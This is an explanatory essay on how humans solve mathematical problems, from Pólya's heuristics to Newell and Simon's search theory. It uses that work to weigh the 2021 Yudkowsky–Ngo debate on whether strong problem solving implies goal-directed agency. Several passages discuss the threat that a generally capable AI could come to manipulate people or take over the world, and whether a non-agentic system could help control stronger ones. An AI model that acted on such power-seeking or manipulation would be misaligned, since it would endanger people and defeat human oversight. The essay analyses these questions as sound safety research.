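# Human mathematical problem solving and the claim that strong problem solving requires consequentialist cognition

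## What did the 2021 argument say about human mathematicians?

Mathematical problem solving is the search for an answer or a proof when no familiar routine will produce one. For most of a century, mathematicians and psychologists have studied how people do this. In 1945 the Hungarian-born mathematician George Pólya published a manual of useful questions for solvers. Later researchers recorded people thinking aloud over problems, compared experts with beginners and examined patients with brain injuries. Since 2021 this work has also been relevant to a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI), over whether a mind can be very good at hard problems without being the kind that pursues goals in the world.

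Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was an early proponent of the idea that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks strong problem solving and consequentialist cognition are closely linked. Richard Ngo, who has worked at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks they are less closely linked. The two argued about it in a written chat on 5 and 8 September 2021, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator. The the question mattered because if people could build a machine that did outstanding science without pursuing goals in the world, they could ask it questions fairly safely, including how to control stronger machines. Neither man had such a machine to examine. In a follow-up conversation, Yudkowsky counted only two major data points on general optimisers, natural selection and human beings.

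### Consequentialist cognition

Yudkowsky uses the term "consequentialist cognition" for choosing steps by their predicted results, working from a desired outcome to the means. Chess is one of the examples in *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). A chess program works out its legal moves, its opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on for many moves ahead. It scores the positions at the ends of these lines and plays the move with the best expected result. A beginner may play the same move because a teacher said to bring out a knight, without predicting what will follow.

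In the chat with Ngo, Yudkowsky put the idea more abstractly. He described some problems as searches for inputs that score highly after passing through a "result function" and then a "result-scoring function". If *f(x)* is the result of step *x*, and *s* gives each result a score, the thinker looks for an *x* that makes *s(f(x))* high. When results are uncertain, the thinker has to weight each score by the result's probability and look for an *x* that makes Σ *P(r | x) s(r)* high, summed over the possible results *r*. The scores then have to be numbers, because a ranking of results is not enough.

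The formula doesn't specify what the results are about. For a chess program, they are all board positions. People's forecasts connect results in different parts of life. In Arbital's example, a good move wins a game, which helps to win a tournament, and the prize money pays for a rental car that someone drives to the supermarket for milk.

Broader agency means having lasting aims about the world beyond the problem and pursuing them across settings and over long periods. Ngo used "agency" in roughly this sense, to mean large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long timeframes.

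Philosophers already used the word "consequentialism" for a moral theory on which the rightness of an act depends on its results. A commenter on the published transcript explained that the moral theory is about what people should base their actions on, while Yudkowsky's term describes a mind that does base its actions on their consequences. Someone who rejects the moral theory and would never lie, whatever the benefit, is still acting on consequences in Yudkowsky's sense when they leave the house early to catch a train.

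The same commenter traced the cognitive sense to a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, which illustrated it with a 1970 experiment on chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were shown two sets of transparent boxes. In one set, each box held the key to the next, and the fifth and last box held food. The other set did not lead to food. The chimpanzees could choose between two starting keys, and they learned to take the one that led to the food. They had to reason backwards through five boxes from the goal to the first action, although nobody thinks chimpanzees have long-range plans for the world.

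### The exchange of 5 and 8 September 2021

Early in the first session, Ngo distinguished "solving intellectual problems" from "achieving outcomes in the world". Yudkowsky did not accept the distinction. He said that every output of an AI affects the world, and that abilities people list separately may be a single underlying ability. He compared them to driving red cars and driving blue cars, where a system that learns one has nearly learned the other, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

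Ngo asked whether this view ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that his model of intelligence ruled out very little. Ngo then gave a more specific case, in which developers train an AI to prove whatever theorems they give it, perhaps by having one system set problems for another to solve. He expected that such an AI could go far beyond human level and still have no goals about real-world outcomes. He cited as some support GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic.

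Yudkowsky answered that Ngo's estimate was predictably biased, because people who do not know what proving theorems takes will imagine the abilities involved to be more separate than they are. He argued that if Ngo knew what humans carry over into mathematics from reasoning about stone handaxes and one another, Ngo would find it more plausible that skill at theorems could carry back to handaxes and to manipulating humans. He set GPT-3 aside as an interaction among a great many memorised shallow patterns, very unlike anything natural selection built.

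Ngo saw an opposite bias. As long as nobody knows the mechanisms behind different human abilities, people will tend to treat those abilities as one thing. Yudkowsky agreed and gave the example that someone who didn't know about the visual cortex and the auditory cortex would be more likely to assume that every thinking being must both see and hear.

They then turned to mathematicians themselves. Ngo said that mathematics seemed to him much more about pattern recognition than being a chief executive is. He said a chief executive needs coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). Yudkowsky replied, "Human math is very much about goals." He said that people want to prove subtheorems on the way to proving theorems.

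These two remarks conflict less than they seem to. Ngo was comparing mathematics with management, while Yudkowsky was pointing to a feature that proof has however much pattern recognition it involves. A mathematician may see at a glance which lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one) will help, and still want it only to prove the theorem.

On 8 September Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on what counts as search, giving the example of a poet who writes line by line. The poet may look only a few words ahead and weigh a couple of options, yet the whole poem ends up highly polished. Yudkowsky replied that planning is one way to succeed at search, and that the strength of the search matters more for judging danger than the details of the planning. Later in the session he discussed long pieces of arithmetic, which consist of many separate thoughts. If each step is sound, the conclusion is true and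 still about numbers, even though nothing in the head checks it against all numbers. He used this to illustrate coherence, in which small steps obey local rules and so all point the same way, and he thought effective choices were coherent in a similar way. This is an attractive account of why correct reasoning works, but it doesn't establish whether the reasoner wants to do anything with the result.

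Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one point in the dialogue as his main argument, since he had fitted his replies to Ngo's questions and would have told someone else something different. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* records that he repeated the request in November to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who had used that phrase in a draft summary. His appeals to human cognition are likewise best read as replies to one sceptic, which he did not rank by importance.

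### Three appeals to human cognition

One of these appeals is to how mathematicians work. They look for intermediate results because those results would help with the final one, which fits the definition of consequentialist cognition exactly. Ngo did not dispute this. In a March 2022 podcast interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he said that planning out subgoals and achieving them on the way to a distant goal felt very core to the concept of general intelligence.

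The argument also appeals to the origin of human mathematical ability. In Ngo's summary of Yudkowsky's position, brains that evolved for hunting on the savannah can quickly learn mathematics, so AIs that learn mathematics might quickly learn a range of other skills. Yudkowsky commented on the summary without objecting to that sentence, and in the follow-up conversation he made a similar point in his own words, that creatures shaped by running around the savannah also went to the moon. He did correct Ngo's statement that he saw a deep connection between solving intellectual problems and taking over the world. Yudkowsky wrote that intellectual problems are not special in this way, and that chipping handaxes has the same connection by default for anyone who learns to do it in a very general way.

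That correction changes what the human case has to show. On Yudkowsky's own account, the danger comes from generality, so people's ability to do mathematics matters mainly as a sign that their abilities are general. The human case is also evidence only that survival skills can carry over to mathematics, whereas the forecast about AI depends on mathematical skill carrying over to other domains.

Yudkowsky also appealed to the character of gifted people such as John von Neumann, who made major contributions to mathematics, physics and computing. He described von Neumann as a fairly reflective man who knew about utility functions (numerical scores for how much an agent prefers each outcome) and helped to generalise them. Von Neumann's achievements, he argued, were not those of a "very specialized hypernerd" who never formed an opinion about politics. In the comments on Ngo's summary, Jaan Tallinn,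 a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, suggested that differences between men and women might be a data point on power-seeking. Yudkowsky replied that men may try to take over the world for reasons unrelated to being smart, but that men and women follow the same reasoning once they are smart enough.

This is weak evidence, because von Neumann is one man, chosen after the fact, and having views on politics is much less than organising one's life around changing the world. Testing whether mathematical ability and worldly ambition go together would require counting the great mathematicians who cared about little besides mathematics as well as those like von Neumann.

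### Traits that occur together

Ngo objects that even if strong problem solving and consequentialist cognition go together in humans, they may not in machines, because a particular history put them together in humans. He named three parts of that history: human ancestors evolved in bodies, in a harsh environment; their genes could not pass on what parents knew, so every child had to learn it afresh; and their social life rewarded people who sought power. Training a neural network on mathematics puts much less pressure on it to seek power.

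Yudkowsky accepted Ngo's premises that the genetic bottleneck had made people more agentic than they would otherwise be, and that humans had developed by surviving all day rather than by doing mathematics. But he denied that people want to take over the world only because it resembles what they evolved to do, and Ngo conceded this point.

Earlier AI successes offer a precedent that supports Ngo's side. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, dated 25 September, begins with the observation that AIs had solved several "grand challenges", including chess, while being far less general than people had expected the task to require. Human grandmasters can also cook a meal and hold a grudge, so observers who had met only human grandmasters might well have supposed that strong chess needed a mind of that kind.

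By the time of the podcast with Filan, Ngo described the remaining disagreement as one of degree. He granted that as general intelligence grows very large, it becomes incredibly hard to stop a system from reasoning about people as means to its ends. But he doubted that general intelligence and this kind of reasoning are so tightly linked in systems slightly or even noticeably better than humans. People have a comparative advantage at expanding into new areas, gathering resources, hunting and fighting. They are not very specialised for mathematical research, so a machine might overtake them at mathematics well before it overtook them at seeking power.

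Yudkowsky and Ngo both argue from the fact that human brains did not evolve for mathematics. Yudkowsky infers that people must do it with general machinery, while Ngo infers that people are a poor guide to how much machinery it takes, since a system built for the purpose might manage with less. The fact alone favours neither of them. Psychologists can investigate which parts of the general machinery a person uses when solving a problem, which would help decide between them.

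The objection shows only that the traits could separate, which Yudkowsky never denied. He was forecasting what the earliest powerful systems would be like by default, when developers had made no special effort to keep the traits apart.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

He conceded a good deal about mathematics. If a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous statement in number theory about sums and their prime factors, were enough to save the world, he said, a plausible though not certain approach would be to build a "shallow" mind. It would learn very many patterns of proof by playing against itself and make up for its lack of deep understanding with wide memory and deep search.

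In the same message as his remark about goals, he said that a mathematician that worked more like GPT-3 would still need some outer framework to direct the search, like the one in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. But he thought that framework might be powerful enough without being reflective, so it would plausibly be much easier to build a mathematician "capable of superhuman formal theorem-proving but not agentic". He acknowledged that this might turn out to be wrong ("lolnope", as he put it), but his model of intelligence did not require it to be. He also expected an AI that became superhuman at theorem-proving to generalise to taking over the world more slowly than AIs that excelled at other things.

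Yudkowsky's concession was narrower than what Ngo had asked for. It covered formal proofs that a computer can check and that need not be explained to anyone, whereas Ngo was thinking of a mind that understood mathematics more deeply than people do. Yudkowsky also saw hardly any overlap between producing such proofs and doing the research that would make advanced AI safe. Still, the concession shows that he did not think proving theorems requires wanting things from the world.

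He suggested that mathematics might be a safer subject than science, because an AI scientist has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it and plan for the effects of the experiments it designs, while pure mathematics doesn't involve this. But he added that working out the causes of what one perceives also plays a part in how humans do mathematics, and may be inseparable from it.

His other concession was about people in general. When Ngo asked for the closest thing to real consequentialism in humans, Yudkowsky said that humans contain only "fragments of consequentialism", which together approximate it imperfectly. But he added that these fragments are why people's actions succeed. A person gets food in one environment and gets food again when moved to a different one, so he argued that something inside the person must, in effect, be searching for movements that lead to food.

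However, the search need not happen at the time of acting. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments occur all over its brain, and it later acts on the adjusted habits without considering alternatives. Arbital calls cases like this pseudoconsequentialism. The behaviour looks as though the animal chose it for its results because earlier results shaped it.

This makes the claim about humans hard to test. In the follow-up conversation, Yudkowsky added that consequentialism does not depend on people thinking about consequences in words, and that people who fail to notice it in themselves lack self-knowledge. Ngo wanted examples of successful advance predictions, since people easily overrate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already have. Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions are mostly too obvious to impress anyone, such as that people want some things more than others and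 expect something to happen when they act. Ngo's worry seems right for mathematicians. If a solver who announces her goals supports the theory, and a solver who works by silent habit counts as a fragment or shadow of consequentialism, then no recording of either could be evidence against the theory. A test needs a more definite claim, and there are at least three candidates.

### Goals, control and broader agency

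Suppose a student wants to prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. She sees that it would help to know that *n* is even whenever *n*² is even, so she proves that first. Her goal within the problem is the original proof, and the smaller proof is a subgoal she values only because it serves that goal.

Before that she may have spent twenty minutes on an approach, noticed that she was making no progress, and dropped it. This is control over her own thinking, which means deciding what to try, when to check progress and when to give up on an approach. Plenty of students have goals inside a problem but are bad at control.

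She may also have broader agency, in that she intends to become a mathematician and has chosen her university, friends and summer job with that in mind. Ngo's list of what a chief executive needs mixes control and broader agency, since metacognition belongs to control, while motivation and coherence over long periods belong mostly to agency.

Yudkowsky's remark about subtheorems is evidence for goals within the problem, but it does not establish broader agency. In terms of the formula for search, when the student looks for a lemma, the results she scores are states of a proof, and a lemma scores well if it brings her closer to the theorem. She can score lemmas without considering her career, other people or what happens next week, and the search ends when the proof is complete. She may also have wider ambitions, but her use of the lemma is not evidence of them.

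Yudkowsky's own examples support this. In a later conversation with the writer Scott Alexander, he discussed AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which chooses moves partly by searching a tree of possible continuations. They agreed that such programs are strongly directed at results, and Yudkowsky considered them more consequentialist than humans are most of the time, because so much of what they do is search. He also called AlphaGo "relatively narrowly consequentialist", since it searches only for good play at Go, and he did not expect it to try to improve itself. A system can therefore be more goal-directed within its problem than a person usually is, without having any broader agency.

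Ngo had described a planner that, given a hypothetical situation and a goal, only writes out a plan. He said it would reason about consequences without itself being a consequentialist. Yudkowsky replied on 8 September that such a planner might be somewhat less dangerous, but that giving it the actual world as its hypothetical situation would make it the dangerous kind of system without any internal change. On this view, most of the danger comes from the structure of planning, so it is a mistake to look for a separate ingredient called ambition.

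The 2021 argument has force when applied to planners that can reason about the whole world. It extends to mathematicians only if the search that finds lemmas is the same search that plans a career, applied to different material. Humans may meet this condition, but AlphaGo does not, because nobody can give it the actual world as a board position. Watching successful mathematicians won't settle whether humans do, since nearly all of them also manage a household and plan for their old age, and they could be using either one shared ability or two separate ones. The informative cases would be people who lose the ability to run their lives but can still solve problems, or people who train hard in mathematics but get no better at anything else.

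## How do goals guide the search for a proof?

Yudkowsky said that people want to prove subtheorems on the way to proving theorems. *How to Solve It* (Pólya, 1945) describes at length how they do this. Pólya collected the questions a good teacher asks a student who is stuck, hoping that students would learn to ask themselves the same questions. He ran no experiments and claimed only some experience in solving problems and teaching mathematics. Later researchers found that knowing his questions is not enough to make someone a good solver, but the list is still a good illustration of how a goal helps a solver.

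### Pólya's four phases

Pólya divides problem solving into understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying it out and looking back. The goal matters differently in each stage.

To understand a problem, the solver asks what the unknown is, what the data are and what condition the answer must meet. Until she can say what would count as an answer, she can't tell a promising attempt from a useless one. In a foreword to George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, the mathematician John Conway wrote that this is often the hardest part of research.

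When a solver devises a plan, she uses the goal to search her memory. Pólya advises looking at the unknown and thinking of a familiar problem with the same or a similar unknown. Someone who has to find a length will then recall theorems that give lengths, without searching through the rest of the mathematics she knows.

The goal matters least while the solver carries out the plan. She has to check that each step is correct, and whether a step is correct doesn't depend on where she hopes it will lead.

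Looking back comes after she has reached the goal. She checks the result, tries to derive it another way, and asks whether she can use the result or the method for some other problem. That last question makes sense only if she expects to meet more problems and wants to be ready for them, so the scheme now includes an aim that outlasts the original problem. Pólya complained that even fairly good students shut their books once they had an answer, so they could evidently solve problems without this aim.

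### Changing the problem in order to solve it

Much of the book is about what to do when no plan comes to mind, and most of that advice amounts to working on a different problem for a while.

In one of Pólya's classroom examples, a student has to find the diagonal of a box whose length, width and height are known. She has never seen this problem, but she knows how to find one side of a right-angled triangle from the other two, so she looks for a right-angled triangle with the diagonal as its longest side. The other two sides of this triangle are the height of the box and the diagonal of its base. Finding the diagonal of the base is now an auxiliary problem, which she solves only because she needs the answer to find the diagonal of the box. If the box measures 3 by 4 by 12, the diagonal of the base is 5 and the diagonal of the box is 13.

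Dropping a condition is less obvious. Suppose a solver has to draw a square inside a given triangle, with two corners on the base and one on each of the other sides. The suggestion is to keep only part of the condition and let the fourth corner fall anywhere. It is easy to draw such squares in many sizes, and their fourth corners all lie on one straight line through a corner of the triangle. The fourth corner of the square she wants is the point where that line crosses the third side. She needed the full goal to see which requirement she could relax and to recognise the crossing point as the answer.

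Specialising means trying particular cases first. A textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges suggests counting the squares of every size on a chessboard by starting with boards of 1 × 1, 2 × 2 and 3 × 3, which contain 1, 5 and 14 squares. The increases of 4 and 9 suggest that each larger board adds the next square number, which would give 204 for the full board. The pattern still needs a proof, and the textbook points out that the ultimate goal remains the original problem.

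The same textbook quotes Pólya as saying that if you can't solve a problem, there is an easier one you can solve. Conway's foreword quotes him as saying "there is an easier problem you can't solve: find it". Both are sensible advice, because solving an easier problem may give the solver a method to extend, and getting stuck on one shows her where the difficulty lies.

Generalising a problem can make it easier to solve, even though the solver then has more to prove. Pólya called this the inventor's paradox. Suppose she has to prove that 1 + 3 + 5 and so on, up to any odd number, always gives a square number. She could try to get from each sum to the next, but knowing only that one sum is a square doesn't show that adding the next odd number gives another. If she aims instead to show that the first *n* odd numbers add up to exactly *n*², the step is easy, since *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)².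 She picks the stronger theorem because it implies the one she was set. The goal limits her choice to statements that imply the original, but there are many of these, and she can't tell from the goal which of them will be easier to prove.

### Six quarts from two pails

Working backwards uses the goal more directly. The solver supposes that she already has what she wants and asks what could have come just before it. As Old Dominion University's *Problem Solving* describes the method, she then repeats the question for each earlier step until she reaches something she has been given or can easily get.

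In Pólya's example, someone at a river wants to bring back exactly six quarts of water using two unmarked pails, one that holds nine quarts and one that holds four. She can fill a pail from the river, empty it, or pour from one pail into the other until the first is empty or the second is full.

The six quarts must end up in the large pail. She would have them if she could pour exactly three quarts out of a full large pail, and the small pail will take exactly three if it already holds one. So she wants one quart in the small pail and the large pail full. She could pour that quart from the large pail and then refill the large pail, if she could first get exactly one quart in the large pail. She can, because taking four quarts from nine twice leaves one. She can do this from the start, so she reverses the order of the steps. The table lists the contents of the nine-quart pail first and the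 four-quart pail second.

| Move | Action | Contents | Large pail's distance from six quarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fill the large pail | (9,0) | 3 |
| 2 | Fill the small pail from the large one | (5,4) | 1 |
| 3 | Empty the small pail | (5,0) | 1 |
| 4 | Fill the small pail from the large one | (1,4) | 5 |
| 5 | Empty the small pail | (1,0) | 5 |
| 6 | Pour the last quart into the small pail | (0,1) | 6 |
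| 7 | Fill the large pail | (9,1) | 3 |
| 8 | Top up the small pail from the large one | (6,4) | 0 |

After two moves she is only one quart short, but to solve the problem she has to move away from six quarts. By move 6 the large pail is as far from six as it was at the start. A solver who refused every move away from six would be stuck at five. Reasoning backwards gives her a different target, one quart in the small pail, and the middle moves are progress toward it.

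The puzzle has only 50 combinations of whole quarts. Every move leaves at least one pail empty or full, which rules out 24 of them, and she can reach the other 26. From most of these she has a choice of four moves, so working forwards means a lot of guessing. Working backwards, she finds only two states, (9,1) and (2,4), from which a single move brings the large pail to six quarts. The route through (2,4) begins by filling the small pail and takes sixteen moves.

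A computer could solve the pail problem without any of this reasoning, by visiting the 26 states one after another and stopping at the first with six quarts in the large pail. The goal would then serve only as a stopping rule. Most proofs involve far too many possible steps for this to work, so the solver also needs to use the goal to decide where to look.

### Newell and Simon's theory

*The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that Newell took a class from Pólya as a physics student. In the 1950s he joined Herbert Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw in trying to describe problem solving precisely enough for a computer to do it. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes their Logic Theorist, a program that looks for proofs in elementary logic. The three gave it 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North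 Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. It proved 38, about half of those in under a minute each. They estimated that their best exhaustive search method would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in minutes.

The program saved much of this time by working back from the theorem. If it had to prove B and already had a theorem of the form "A implies B", it made A its new problem. If it had to prove "a implies c" and had "a implies b", it tried to prove "b implies c". Its attempt at "p implies p" shows both methods. Working back through one theorem left it having to prove p, a dead end because p can stand for any statement, true or false. Later it found the theorem that p implies "p or p". It then had to show that "p or p" implies p, which was an axiom.

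The Logic Theorist kept a list of the subproblems it generated and applied the same few methods to each. In his dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that some problems are hard because they contain many subproblems, and that an easy way to solve them all is to use patterns that overlap and fit together. He thought many kinds of search would find such patterns before finding a separate solution for each subproblem. The Logic Theorist reused its methods in this way, but all its subproblems were formulas to prove, like the original problem, so its success shows only that methods can be general within logic.

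Newell and colleagues also tested how much an intermediate result helps. With all the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. With only the axioms, it failed, but when they added one earlier theorem, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. The program had not identified that theorem as a useful subgoal. Some of the direction in the search came from people, because Whitehead and Russell had put the theorems in a helpful order and the researchers chose which to supply.

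None of this established that people search in the same way. The researchers had not fitted the program to records of human solvers, and the resemblances they listed were qualitative. Simon and Newell admitted in their 1971 article *Human Problem Solving* that the early evidence had been thin. By then they had compared programs with people thinking aloud as they worked on chess, logic proofs and number puzzles.

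In their theory, a solver represents a problem as a space of states. A state is what she knows about the problem at a given moment, an operator is a step that takes her from one state to another, and a goal test is how she checks whether she has reached a solution. In the pail puzzle, the states are the pairs of quantities, the operators are filling, emptying and pouring, and the test is whether the large pail holds six quarts.

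One of their number puzzles asks people to replace letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT becomes a correct sum, given that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, yet many people finish in ten minutes or less. They start with the column that has the fewest unknowns. Since 5 + 5 = 10, T must be 0, and the carried 1 helps with the next column. The recordings suggest that people get through about ten states a minute, so even a few thousand states are too many for them to search exhaustively in practice.

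To choose among so many states, people often use means-ends analysis, which Newell and Simon built into a program called the General Problem Solver. In outline it works like this:

1. Compare the present state with the goal. If they match, stop.
2. Otherwise pick a difference between them, and find an operator that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the operator can act on the present state, apply it and return to step 1.
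4. If it can't, make a subgoal of reaching a state on which it can act, and run the whole procedure on that subgoal. Then apply the operator and return to step 1.
5. If a subgoal looks no easier than an earlier one, drop it and try another operator.

Step 4 makes the procedure recursive, since a subgoal can have subgoals of its own. The reference page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces the program's record of turning one formula into another. The program rejected one subgoal because it was no easier than one it already had. Later, it had "(P or Q) and R" and needed "(Q or P) and R". Only the left-hand parts differed, so it set the goal of reducing that difference and applied the rule for swapping the two sides of an "or", which completed the transformation.

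Pólya had given students nearly the same advice when he asked whether they could change the unknown or the data to bring the two closer together. But the method works only if the solver measures the right difference. In the pail puzzle, a solver who measures how many quarts the large pail is short of six is measuring the wrong difference.

Newell and Simon kept this procedure at the centre of their theory for about a decade. They explained that results from a wider range of tasks then showed it to be a special case of more general ways of extracting information from a problem. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, gave it a larger role. He thought their analysis of it could serve as a general account of the structure of human cognition, once psychologists had added an explanation of why performance varies and improves with practice. Simon and Newell's more modest view fits better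 with the finding that experts often reason forwards from what they are given.

### What the outcomes are about

The theory closely matches Yudkowsky's picture of a search for an input *x* whose result, *f(x)*, gets a high score from a scoring function *s*. In the pail problem, *x* is a sequence of moves, *f(x)* is the pair of quantities left in the pails, and *s* gives 1 to a state with six quarts in the large pail and 0 to any other. In a proof, *x* is a sequence of steps, *f(x)* is the line they lead to, and the score depends on whether that line is the theorem. The solver doesn't need probabilities because each sequence has only one possible result.

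Individual steps are less clearly consequentialist. People thinking aloud as they worked on logic problems often said things like "it looks like Rule 7 would apply here", which Simon and Newell treat as a judgement about which operator is promising. The speaker may be predicting what Rule 7 will produce, or may only be recognising a kind of formula it has worked on before. Either way, she keeps the formulas that bring her nearer to the theorem and abandons the others, so the search as a whole is consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense.

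The outcomes here are positions in a problem, as they were with the student's lemma about even numbers. The 26 states and the score concern only the pails, not what the person at the river wants the water for.

Yudkowsky would object to looking for the danger in the solver's motives. In the comments on his dialogue with Ngo, a reader proposed distinguishing systems that achieve outcomes effectively from systems built to consider and compare outcomes. Yudkowsky wanted to begin with effectiveness alone: "Understand the work before understanding the engines". By that standard, the pail solver's work is to move water between two pails, and the Logic Theorist's work is to produce lines of logic. A stronger Logic Theorist would prove harder theorems, but its operators would still act only on formulas.

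Better evidence for his view is that people use the same procedure for practical problems. In their 1972 book, Newell and Simon illustrated means-ends analysis with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The parent needs to reduce the distance between the son and the school, and a car can do that. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know the parent needs one, so the parent telephones. This chain of subgoals has the same form as the search for a lemma. Newell and colleagues likewise expected a person's way of solving mathematical problems to resemble that person's way of choosing a chess move.

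However, the procedure is a small part of what the parent needs. The parent must also know that cars cover distance, that cars need batteries and that shops answer the telephone. The General Problem Solver had no such knowledge, so before it could start on any task, someone had to give it a description of the goal, terms for describing states, and a list of operators with the conditions for using each. Simon and Newell thought that only a few broad features of human problem solving stay the same across tasks and people, such as doing one thing at a time and holding only a few symbols in short-term memory. They thought much of the rest depends on the structure of the task.

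This weakens Yudkowsky's comparison of abilities to driving red cars and driving blue cars. Someone who can drive a red car already has every operator needed to drive a blue one, whereas proving theorems in logic gives a person a procedure that would also help with the school run, but none of the operators the school run requires.

But people are good at acquiring operators. Given an unfamiliar puzzle, they can decide what the states and moves are and start searching within minutes. Perhaps this is the general ability Yudkowsky had in mind, and the theory barely addresses it. Critics complained that it explains behaviour only after someone has specified the problem space, and Simon and Newell conceded that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" about where problem spaces come from.

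### When the question changes

The choice of problem space can matter more than the search within it. Simon and Newell give the example of a knockout tennis tournament with 109 players, and ask how to arrange the pairings to minimize the number of matches. There are far too many possible draws to compare, but a solver who counts the players left after each match sees that every match removes one player, so any draw takes exactly 108 matches.

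Asvin G.'s *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* argues that hard mathematics regularly requires a change of this kind. One of its examples is the eighteenth-century puzzle of whether a walk through Königsberg could cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Each failed attempt rules out one route and gives almost no information about the rest. Leonhard Euler saw that a walker who enters a piece of land must also leave it, so every piece except the first and last needs an even number of bridges. All four pieces of land in Königsberg had an odd number, so no such walk was possible. Counting bridges answers the question in seconds, but someone whose only operators were routes could not have taken that step.

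Euler kept the same question while he changed the terms in which he worked on it. Asvin G. also suggests that mathematicians with no proof in sight hold many statements with varying degrees of confidence, and look for side questions whose answers would shift their confidence in the main statement. A calculation that takes someone from 50% to 95% confidence in a conjecture is very informative, even if none of it ends up in the proof. This is a proposal rather than a finding from recordings of mathematicians at work. If it is right, Yudkowsky's formula for uncertain results, Σ *P(r | x) s(r)*, applies to a good deal of exploration that seems aimless. The step *x* is the side question, *r* is a possible answer, and *s(r)* is how much that answer would change the solver's mind.

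Mathematicians sometimes change a conjecture while trying to prove it. In *Proofs and Refutations*, a series of articles from 1963 and 1964, the philosopher Imre Lakatos retold the history of one theorem as a classroom argument. The theorem is that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a student describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The class could declare that a hollow cube is not a proper solid. They could limit the theorem to solids without dents or holes. Or they could find the step in their proof that fails for the hollow cube and write the assumption behind it into the theorem. Each response changes either the claim they are defending or the meaning of its terms.

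Later mathematicians stopped treating exceptions to the formula as a nuisance and used the sum, which was supposed to be the same for everything, to tell surfaces apart. Asvin G. explains that for a graph suitably drawn on a surface with *g* holes, the sum is 2 − 2*g*, so it is 2 on a sphere and 0 on a ring-shaped surface.

The class had an ill-structured problem, one whose test of success is not fully specified, and the students worked out part of the test as they went along. In terms of the formula, they were revising *s* during the search. Their goal could be described as fixed, to find a true and interesting theorem about solids, but that goal is too vague to guide the search. It doesn't determine whether a quick restriction to solids without dents is better than a slower search for the hidden assumption, and the students could hardly have defined "interesting" in advance so as to settle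 this. A defender of the fixed-goal model can always add a higher goal that each revision serves, but if every change of mind can be explained this way, the model is compatible with any search.

New concepts are also hard to explain as steps chosen for their predicted results. Asvin G. values a concept partly for the questions it opens that nobody could have asked before. Euler could foresee that counting bridges would settle the Königsberg puzzle, but not that Google's PageRank algorithm would also rely on treating a network as points joined by lines. So he could not have chosen the idea by predicting most of what made it valuable.

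The fixed-goal model therefore describes work on a set problem well, including long detours through lemmas and special cases, but it does not describe well how mathematicians choose problems. Mathematicians who choose their own problems also come closer to broader agency than the person with the pails does. Their preference for one kind of mathematics over another outlasts any single theorem, and can give them reasons to want time, colleagues and a university post. That preference leads them to plan for these things only if they also know how to get them, and the search for a proof does not provide that knowledge.

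## How do solvers keep control of their search?

Pólya's questions give a solver plenty of things to try, but she still has to decide which to try first and when to give up on it. These decisions, called control, are about the solver's own work, whereas a subgoal is a result about the problem.

SERC's *What's All The Fuss About Metacognition?*, a teaching resource page, quotes an essay by Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who turned to research on education. Schoenfeld asked how well people keep track of what they are doing, and how well, if at all, they use what they notice to guide their next actions. These abilities are separate, since a student may know that she is stuck and still continue with the same approach.

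### Why Pólya's advice is hard to follow

When Schoenfeld began his research in 1975, mathematicians who read Pólya felt his descriptions were right, but nobody had managed to teach students to use the strategies effectively. Schoenfeld (1992), in *Learning to Think Mathematically*, cites studies from 1967 and 1973 in which students learned general heuristics but failed to apply them in new areas. AI researchers had similar trouble. They found Pólya's work wise but too informal to build on, an attitude Newell summed up as "Polya revered and Polya ignored".

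Schoenfeld's explanation was that Pólya's descriptions let people recognise a strategy but don't give enough detail for a newcomer to carry it out. For example, he gives three problems in which the advice to "try special cases" means three different things. In the first, *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

| Problem | Special cases that help | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
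| Find a short formula for 1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! and so on, up to *n*/(*n* + 1)! | *n* = 1, 2 and 3, which give 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24 | The sum is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1)! |
| Compare the roots of a polynomial with the roots of the one that has the same coefficients in reverse order | Polynomials that are easy to factorise, such as (2*x* + 1)(*x* + 4)(3*x* − 2) | The roots of one are the reciprocals of the roots of the other |
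| Start with two numbers and make each new number the average of the last two. Do the numbers settle down? | Starting with 0 and 1, which gives 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 11/16 | They approach a point two-thirds of the way from the first number to the second |

A student who has just solved the first problem may approach the second the same way, working through polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and waste a lot of time.

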